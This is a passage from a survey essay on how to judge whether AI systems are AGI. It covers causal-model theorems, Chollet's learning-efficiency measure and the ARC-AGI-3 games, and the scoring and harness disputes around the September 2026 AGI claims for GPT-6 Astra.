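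Small mistakes make the result less exact. If the agent could lose up to 10 cents of expected reward per bet, it might switch when the overall chance was anywhere between 47.5% and 52.5%. From its first switch, we could then infer only that p was between about 34% and 41%.

Richens and Everitt make several assumptions:

- The agent does well after every change of a certain kind to the variables in its environment, including ones it cannot observe. These changes include fixing a variable at some value, or shifting it without regard to the other variables, and random mixtures of such changes.
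- The agent's decision does not affect the things its reward depends on. Betting on a car fits this condition, but driving one does not.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves. If one choice were always best, the agent could make it without learning anything.
- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, for example one where a variable changes how much the reward varies but not its average.

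The agent also knows which change has happened, which makes the task easier. This does not weaken the result, because an agent that needs a causal model for the easier task also needs one for the harder task.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already had a treatment. The doctor cannot try out random decisions on the new patients, so to keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI that handled such moves equally well would need equally accurate knowledge of these causes and effects.

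A 2025 proof extends the idea from changes in the environment to a range of tasks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) summarises it as showing that any agent that can generalise across a sufficiently broad range of tasks must have learned a world model. The paper also treats world modelling as something still needed to build general agents, and describes a language model trained specially for it. The two claims are compatible because the proof does not show that any existing agent generalises broadly enough.

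### What the theorems leave open about question answering

No benchmark comes close to checking the first assumption of Richens and Everitt. In an environment with ten yes-or-no variables, a tester could leave each one alone, fix it at yes, fix it at no or reverse it. These options give more than a million combinations, not counting random mixtures. Richens and Everitt still expect an agent that copes with a smaller set of changes to reveal part of the causal model. A thousand correct answers might therefore be evidence of some causal knowledge, but not of a complete model.

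The theorem is also about a model that the agent has learned, whereas a CLadder question supplies the causal diagram and the probabilities, and the system only has to calculate with them. A system could do this perfectly without having learned what happens when someone drops a glass. Conversely, an agent might make excellent decisions in its environment but be unable to answer written questions about it.

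Richens and Everitt also use "learned a causal model" broadly, to mean that someone could reconstruct a causal model from enough of the agent's decisions. They do not prove that the agent stores a causal diagram or reasons step by step. The reconstructed model covers the effects of interventions, but answering every counterfactual question would require more.

Researchers can look for a model inside a system more directly. Richens and Everitt describe a study in which other researchers trained a small GPT model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had formed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position, even for positions outside its training data. This is stronger evidence than correct moves alone, because it shows that the model used its representation of the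 board. Finding a comparable representation of everyday physics in a large language model would be far harder, since Othello has only 64 squares and fixed rules.

### Is it enough to answer what-if questions?

Chen and colleagues, who believe that AGI already exists, think that critics ask for too much when they judge whether a system has a world model. According to ZDNet Korea, they say it only requires being able to answer questions about what would happen if circumstances were different. Their example is dropping a glass and a pillow on a tile floor, where leading language models correctly predict that the glass will break and the pillow will not.

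This view is deflationary because it defines having a world model by what a system can do, whatever its internal structure. That is an advantage for testing, since we judge other people's understanding in the same way. But some critics use the term "world model" differently. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus uses it to mean an explicit representation of the world, and argues that language models lack one. He finds it astonishing that they do as well as they do without it. He could therefore accept every correct answer about glasses and pillows and still deny that the system has a world model in his sense.

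Other critics argue that behaviour is not enough. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter in Nature, Vannacci (2026) points out that engineers designed language models to predict the next piece of text. He thinks this known mechanism fully explains their answers, so there is no need to credit them with understanding. But we can know what a system was trained to predict without knowing how it makes its predictions. The Othello model was trained only to predict the next move, and it learned to represent the board to do so. Vannacci would accept evidence of AGI only if a system's known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour. Any program that people understood completely would fail this condition, however intelligent it was.

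Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. Researchers once trained pigeons to tell photographs with people from those without, and the pigeons could sort new photographs too. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason about people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite medical tests in which AI models stayed accurate when key information was missing, but became unstable after small changes to the questions. The results on CLadder follow a similar pattern.

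Under the deflationary definition, the process does not matter as long as the answers are right. The more effective reply is therefore that the questions about the glass and the pillow are too easy. Many texts mention broken glasses, so a correct answer could come from a causal model or from familiar phrases, and the two would produce different answers only in unfamiliar cases. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* compares this to the astronomer Johannes Kepler and the physicist Isaac Newton, whose models both predicted the same thing well, though Newton's ideas also worked for new tasks. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* warns that an AI model that does well in one setting might break down if the task or environment changes slightly.

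Chen and colleagues can accept this reply and keep their definition if they require good answers to a wide range of unfamiliar what-if questions. A tester might ask about a glass that falls two centimetres, a pillow soaked in water and frozen solid, or a tile floor under a metre of honey. If a system's decisions stayed nearly optimal across a large enough set of such changes, Richens and Everitt's theorem would suggest that it had the information in a causal model. The main dispute would then be how many questions are enough and how different they must be from the training data. Marcus's demand for an explicit representation would remain, but it is not clear why a system that never failed in practice would need one.

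### Passing by recall and failing for other reasons

A criterion based on correct answers can still pass a system that lacks a causal model or fail one that has it. A system may pass by recalling facts or recognising the format of the questions. Keeping the test questions private prevents a system from memorising them, but CLadder shows that this is not enough if the generator or examples of its output are public. Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping the generator private as well, or comparing every language model with a simple classifier trained on the public examples. A language model that scored 90% would then get little credit if the classifier scored 87%.

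The opposite error occurs when a system has the ability but answers wrongly because of how the question is worded. Clarke and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, apparently with its reasoning mode turned off, the same question 100 times, and it was always right. When they changed "hard-working" to "working", which was irrelevant to the problem, it was almost always wrong. On a nearly identical question it was right only 8% of the time, and removing any one of several words raised this to nearly 100%. Either question alone would be misleading about what the model can do.

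Testers can ask each question in several versions, but they must then decide how to score the answers. If credit requires four correct yes-or-no answers, a system that guesses will earn it about 6% of the time. A system that understands the problem but gets one wording in ten wrong will earn it about 66% of the time. Requiring all four correct answers reduces false passes but increases false failures. Averaging the four answers is fairer to the second system but gives the guesser 50%. Testers also can't rely on consistency alone, because a system with a mistaken causal model could give the same wrong answer every time.

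Poor vision can also cause a false failure, as it might on IntPhys 2. To check for this, testers could describe the same events in words, or first ask the system where the ball was at each moment. If it correctly reported that the ball was in front of a wall with no gap and then behind it, but still called the event possible, the problem would be its understanding of solid objects. If it got the positions wrong, the test would have measured its vision instead.

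## Should the test be how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar task?

A system can do well on most tests of knowledge or work by training for a long time on similar tasks. A score earned this way is weak evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar task. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new tasks, and his idea led to the ARC-AGI series of puzzles and games.

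### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can make a system skilled at any single task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well had to learn it and could probably learn many other things. A chess program's skill may come from methods that its programmers wrote for chess, in which case it is better evidence of their intelligence than of the program's.

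Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill a system gains on new tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and practice. In simplified form, each task contributes

value of the task × skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. The terms mean the following:

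- Skill is how well the system does the task after training.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the behaviour that the task finally requires differs from the simplest behaviour that worked in training, allowing for what the system knew at the start.
- Prior knowledge is the part of the solution that the system had before training.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives in training. Repeated lessons count only if the system failed to learn from them the first time.

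Chollet measures generalisation difficulty, prior knowledge and experience as fractions of the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task. Suppose this program is 1,000 bits long. System A starts with 100 bits of it, gets 300 from practice and has to work out the other 600. Dividing its generalisation difficulty by the sum of its prior knowledge and experience gives 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5. System B starts with 500 bits, gets 300 from practice and works out the other 200, which gives 0.25. If both reach the same skill level, A gets six times as much credit.

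Chollet's measure gives a system almost no credit for a task it can already do when the task is first presented. A language model that learned chemistry in training would get little credit for answering chemistry questions, however useful its answers were. This is a strange result for anyone who counts knowledge as part of intelligence, as Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory does. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of Chollet's paper in dialogue form, doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. Chollet wanted a definition that would be useful for research, and does not claim that his is the one true definition.

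To compare people and machines fairly, he would use tasks that rely only on knowledge people seem to be born with. This knowledge includes a basic grasp of small numbers and geometry, and the ideas that objects persist, that they cannot pass through one another, and that some things pursue goals. He would exclude words and learned symbols such as arrows.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already proposed a formal measure of general ability. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define the intelligence of an agent π as

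Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in it. The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a complexity of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one with 20.

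Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight so that agents that prefer simple explanations score higher. For example, most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58 next.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low on this measure because it could earn rewards only at chess. A basic program that recorded which actions had led to rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well a person would do, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses.

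Their measure, like Chollet's, favours broad ability over skill at one task. But it scores an agent the same whether the agent earns reward through built-in knowledge or through learning, whereas Chollet's measure divides by prior knowledge and experience.

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because it depends on the length of the shortest program that describes each environment. To find that program, a tester would have to rule out every shorter one, but some programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the difficulty to this "halting problem" and suggests games as a practical substitute. There are also infinitely many environments, so a tester could try only a sample. Legg and Hutter accept this and call their formula a definition, not a practical test. Chollet's formula depends on the same kind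 of program length, so nobody can calculate it exactly either.

### From puzzles to games

Chollet released his own test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. It shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Leading models now score close to full marks on this test and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

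Some of that progress may be the kind of skill Chollet said developers could produce with enough training. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded to run the tests, suspects that models have trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that during a test, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC code numbers for colours in its reasoning, such as 3 for green, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or the code.

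ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and the option to click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do, the rules and what counts as winning. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes do not help.

The first level of each game is deliberately easy. A player might press each key in turn, notice that one moves a block, and see the level end when the block reaches a certain corner. That suggests a rule and a goal, which the player can test on the next level. Later levels add new rules and combine them with the old ones. In the maze-like game tu93, for example, the player has to deal with guards and moving patrols as well as find a way through.

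The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make every game different. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions put together.

Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 private games to test companies' models and keeps another 55 for its competition. The private games are harder and have mostly different rules. The foundation ignores scores on the public games. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying moves people had made.

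### Comparing actions with people's

A system earns credit for each level it completes, based on how many actions it needed compared with people:

level score = (human baseline / system's actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 would score 1%. Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to the system's actions penalises systems that try moves at random. Reasoning and other internal steps do not count as actions. A system that beats the baseline can score up to 115% on a level, according to the foundation's paper and *VISTA* (2026), a study of a visual harness for the games. However, the formula printed in the foundation's paper would allow about 132%.

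Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15. A system that matched people on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 6/15, or 40%. A system that finished all five levels but took twice as many actions as people did on each would score only 25%. The total therefore does not show how many levels a system can complete. To limit costs, testers stop a system once it has taken five times as many actions as people did on a level.

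The foundation collected the human baseline at a test centre in San Francisco, where it recorded 486 members of the public playing 414 candidate games without instructions. Ten people tried each game, and each person had about 20 minutes. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. The foundation accepted a game only if at least two people completed every level.

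For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by number of actions and uses the middle result as the baseline. If four or five people completed the level, the baseline is the third-best result. At launch, the foundation used a stricter baseline, the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but its rule guarantees only that at least two in ten people solved each one. If four in ten people finished a level, the baseline reflects the performance of a fairly good player, because most testers did not finish. Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%. An average adult might well score lower, since people lose credit for failing to finish a game or for using more actions than the baseline.

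### Results in 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best published score was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. The foundation's revised figures in April put Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. The table shows how scores then rose on the private games that the foundation uses to test companies' models. The models did not use their companies' own tools for managing context in any of these tests.

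| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, revised in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| by July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Astra's score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also gives a score of 99.9% with a different harness. With that harness and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that this was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

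Once the best AI models have worked out the rules of a game, they usually play about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had instead expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people, even after they learned to finish the games.

Astra's notes show part of how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record details such as the turn number, its position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing. In a separate experiment where it could write and run code, Astra wrote a program to find its way through the maze in tu93, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols.

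Stronger models have come out since September, so Astra's result may not be the best that current systems can achieve. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, now leads Artificial Analysis's general ranking, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

### Should a test judge the model or the whole system?

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it uses compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long conversation. The table gives Astra's scores and the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

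| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| high | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| none | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes this as evidence that the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. It also points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

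The dispute had begun in July, when OpenAI was puzzled by Sol's low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes retesting Sol with retained reasoning and compaction. Sol now completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a new score of 38.3%. That is nearly five times the earlier 7.8%, although OpenAI's title says scores tripled, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

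One argument for testing models with as little help as possible is that a high score can partly reflect the intelligence of the people who designed the harness. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. A shared minimal harness also makes it easier to compare models from different companies, and the ARC Prize Foundation argues that an AGI should not need special help with each new task.

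The case for testing the whole system is that the adapter gives Astra no advice about the games. In Chollet's terms, a strategy written by a person would add to the system's prior knowledge. Letting a model keep its own reasoning adds no outside knowledge. The people who set the baseline could also remember what they were thinking one move earlier, so a model that loses its reasoning after each action has a handicap they did not.

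Chollet made a similar distinction when he replied to OpenAI. He rejected harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to all of a company's customers. Companies would then use different settings, which he thought acceptable if they reported them and the cost.

This rule seems better for comparing systems with people. The Standard harness measures both learning and the ability to write good notes, and a system could write poor notes without being a slow learner. ARC Prize still wants an AGI to succeed under those conditions, and now reports both scores. Neither score measures whether a system could remember a game days later, as the memory tests in some cognitive batteries require.

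Tools that run code are harder to justify, because the people tested had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. A system with a code interpreter could build a copy of the game and try thousands of moves in it without taking any actions in the actual game. Its score might then reflect fast computation as much as efficient learning.

### Do small games measure general learning?

ARC Prize does not treat Astra's 99.9% score as proof of AGI, and warned at launch that even a perfect score would not be proof. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games cover only a small part of that. They have fixed rules and a definite end, while many real problems have neither.

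They also test learning over a very short time, since the median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Someone learning a trade has to build on earlier lessons for years, often without a clear signal that a level is complete.

A more basic objection, which follows from Chollet's own formula, is that ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes during a game but not what it learned before the game started. A model trained on a million similar games might need very few actions in a new one because of that training. The foundation tries to prevent this by keeping the private games unlike the public ones, but it cannot measure how much a company's training data helped.

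The Decoder raised this possibility for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. ARC Prize credited the model's lead to better reasoning. But on Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with the model having trained on similar games, although his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

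Low scores can mislead too, because some of the difficulty may be in seeing the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public games in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 29 steps per level and people averaged 47, although the model had scored only 0.40% on the official test in the foundation's April figures. Five games is a small sample, and people may find strings of text harder to read than pictures.

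The foundation disagrees that perception is the obstacle, citing Opus 4.6's score of 97.1% with the Duke harness. But that harness let the model analyse its earlier moves with code, which could have made up for poor vision. A fairer test would give people and models the same new games in both formats. If models did worse than people only on the grids, their low scores would be poor evidence that they learn slowly.

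## Do the criteria agree about the same system?

GPT-6 Astra played unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do, at least with a harness that preserved its reasoning. Within days of its release in September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the head of Nvidia said that AGI was here. Other tests do not clearly support their claim. Astra completed only about one freelance project in five, and Hendrycks and colleagues' cognitive battery has no published scores for models after GPT-5. Whether Astra counts as AGI therefore depends heavily on the criterion.

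### The claims of September 2026

At the launch on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that in a few years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Axios quoted his words in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman said the term no longer had any link to the agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission-level, spiritual concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026).

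Brockman also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But Business Standard noted that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Brockman left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He never said what Astra had to do to count as AGI, so no test result could prove him wrong.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that AGI had arrived. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that he credited Astra, said it was trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia units, and promised another 400,000 processors. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

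This was Huang's second such declaration of the year (TechSpot, 2026). In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. His standard then, which R&D World describes as modest, was an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. One successful app would show little breadth, because a product can make money without being intelligent, as the iPhone does.

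Gary Marcus replied to the September post within hours. He said Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. According to Expansión, Marcus accepted that Astra had made important progress in areas such as programming but thought it still fell short of conventional definitions of AGI.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation but leaves out many other parts of AGI. He suspects there will never be a single test for AGI because it is meant to be "general". Rebecca Johnson told the magazine that the publicity around Astra went much too quickly from results on particular tests to talk of an "AGI era".

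Huxiu argues that the dispute is evidence against the claim, because nobody would still be arguing if a system had crossed the threshold. This argument is weak because people can agree on all of Astra's scores and still disagree about whether it is AGI, just as biologists who agree on every fact about viruses can disagree about whether viruses are alive.

### Astra and the older tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. These included Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, the robot student test, Nilsson's employment test, benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars, and the Lovelace test, in which a system must create something that its designers cannot explain from the system's design.

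The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace test. It notes that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence either. It lists results for Astra in reasoning, web browsing, programming, cybersecurity, science and office work, all of which a system can do on a computer.

Even within that range, the scores vary greatly. OpenAI reported that the same model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate workflows with many steps.

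The society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. In the same week, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra helped to formalise and check it. The proof is therefore evidence about what OpenAI can build, but it does not show that Astra could have found it.

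A missing result does not mean that Astra failed the test. For example, nobody knows whether Astra could control a robot well enough to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Hendrycks and colleagues would not require it to, because their definition leaves out movement and touch. The comparison shows that few of the older tests have been run on Astra, but it cannot show how many of the tests an AGI should have to pass.

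### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

The society's list includes ten tasks that Marcus chose for a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. The two agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that a panel of judges would decide whether AI systems could do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027. If they can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The society describes success on eight tasks as strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

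Three of the ten tasks require work good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or, for a scientific discovery, a Nobel Prize. A system must succeed at eight tasks to pass, so even one that did the other seven perfectly would need to succeed at one of these three, which almost no person could do. One reader commented under Marcus and Brundage's post that these tasks verge on superintelligence, and Forrester made a similar objection after Astra's release.

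The list therefore works much better as a sufficient criterion than a necessary one. A single system that did eight of the tasks would be hard to dismiss as narrow, but one that did only seven might still be more capable than almost any person. The bet is also worded more loosely than a test of one system. It refers to what "AI systems" can do, so one program might write the screenplay while another makes the discovery.

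According to a post quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote at Astra's launch that no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten, as far as he knew. A few days later he estimated that Astra might meet one or two.

Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus also co-wrote Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. Marcus made his bet with Brundage at the end of 2024, nearly a year before that definition appeared, so he did not invent its tasks to exclude Astra. But he has endorsed two very different standards, since a system could meet the definition without writing anything worthy of a Pulitzer, which is one of the bet's tasks.

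### DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, published in 2023, avoids a single threshold by grading performance and generality separately. It has five levels of performance:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
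| Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | better than every person |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. A chess program can be superhuman but narrow. To qualify for the general version, a system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some.

This rule prevents a few very high scores from making up for many low ones. Suppose a system is at the 99th percentile on 40 of 100 tasks and at the 30th percentile on the other 60. It is still an emerging AGI because it reaches the competent level on only 40 tasks, even though its average percentile of 57.6 seems competent.

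According to Aguilera Briones, "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI. DeepMind's researchers did not think any public system had reached it. They also graded autonomy on a separate scale, so a very capable system that acts only when asked can rate high on performance and low on autonomy.

Forrester's title calls Astra "just barely competent". If that is a grade on DeepMind's scale, Astra would have to match at least half of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. None of the tests Astra has taken covers such a wide range.

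Separating the two dimensions helps to explain why experienced researchers disagree. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, interviewed three of them for Scientific American:

- Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google judges by generality. He argues that the first large language models were already AGI, although they were barely articulate, because learning to predict text gave them an open-ended range of abilities.
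- Joscha Bach, who helped to establish AGI as a field, judges by efficiency. He thinks that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn and reason much better.
- Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does nothing he could not do himself, only faster. He thinks it still lacks a creative spark.

Agüera y Arcas would date AGI to several years before Astra, while Bach and Goertzel think it has not arrived. None of their views depends on disputing Astra's scores.

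### The argument that AGI already exists

Chen and colleagues' February 2026 commentary in Nature also implies that Huang's announcement was late. The four writers, two of them philosophers, wrote that "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence", as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reported.

They define general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Breadth means competence in several domains, and depth means real proficiency in each. ZDNet Korea gives their list of four things that general intelligence does not require:

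- Perfection. A good physicist does not have to be as good as Einstein.
- Universality. An octopus can control eight arms separately and many insects see light that people cannot, but nobody calls people unintelligent for lacking these abilities.
- Similarity to people. Turing wrote in 1950 that a thinking machine need not copy the structure of the brain.
- Superintelligence. No person outperforms people in nearly every field, so it would be unfair to expect this of a machine.

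Chen and colleagues then look for evidence at three levels of difficulty, which Johnson describes. The Turing-test level includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold medals at international olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues conclude that leading language models have met the first two levels, and that the third is unnecessary because few people could meet it.

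They also answer the common objection that language models have no body. They argue that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. They accept that the models do not set their own goals, but argue that an oracle that spoke only when questioned could still be intelligent, and that autonomy matters more for moral responsibility than for intelligence.

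The last reply conflicts with OpenAI's charter, which requires an AGI to be "highly autonomous". An oracle that answered every question brilliantly but never acted could meet Chen and colleagues' criteria but not the charter's definition. The criteria also conflict over memory. People with severe amnesia can still reason and talk well, and few would deny that they have general intelligence. If general intelligence does not require every cognitive ability, GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage need not disqualify it, though it prevents a full score on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery.

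Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that claims like this one confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility, which had always been central to the idea of AGI. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing. A child has general intelligence in their sense, but investors would not expect a company that announced AGI to mean a system as capable as a child.

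Chen and colleagues say they judge machines by the same reasoning people use to judge each other. This is their most appealing argument, but it is vulnerable. We can safely assume that a student who wins a gold medal in mathematics also remembers last week and notices when a plan has stopped working, but GPT-5's uneven profile shows that we can't safely assume the same of a machine.

Their definition also doesn't specify what counts as "sufficient". They give examples of expert performance but no minimum number of domains, so they and their critics could agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether it is enough. In a survey of AI researchers, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce human-level AI. Chen and colleagues attribute such disagreement partly to the vagueness of the term "AGI", and also to fear of losing jobs and the commercial interests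 attached to the term.

### A framework for judging the definitions

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones proposed DAF-AGI, a framework for judging definitions of AGI instead of AI systems. It rates how well each definition would work as a public standard, on five criteria:

- Testability: independent people could apply the test and agree on the result.
- Generality: the definition requires breadth, and nobody can choose the tasks after seeing how a system performs.
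- Autonomy: the definition states clearly whether a system has to set its own goals. A clear "no" scores as well as a clear "yes".
- Comparison: the definition specifies the group or standard that the system has to match.
- Stability: the rule keeps its meaning over time, so that people can compare old and new results.

Aguilera Briones grouped definitions into families by what they count as an achievement and rated one example from each family, but did not add up the ratings because a total would hide the reasons for them.

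| Example | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at many tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| OpenAI's charter | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Levels of AGI | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' battery | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency and ARC-AGI | high | high | partial | high | partial |

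A sixth position holds that AGI has no single definition because people value different abilities. It offers no threshold to test, so Aguilera Briones gave it only one rating, low for testability.

The paper then applies the definitions to the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can pass if AGI means outperforming people on a suitable set of tasks. It fails on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery, which also refers to a well-educated adult but requires matching that adult in all ten abilities. The systems were only "emerging" on the Levels of AGI. They also failed on learning efficiency, because the best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles. Aguilera Briones thought the claim could not be decided under OpenAI's charter without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

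These verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025. The verdict against AGI under learning efficiency would be harder to defend today, because it relied on a low score and Astra has now scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, although ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI. New results like this can change the verdict within a family of criteria without settling which family to use.

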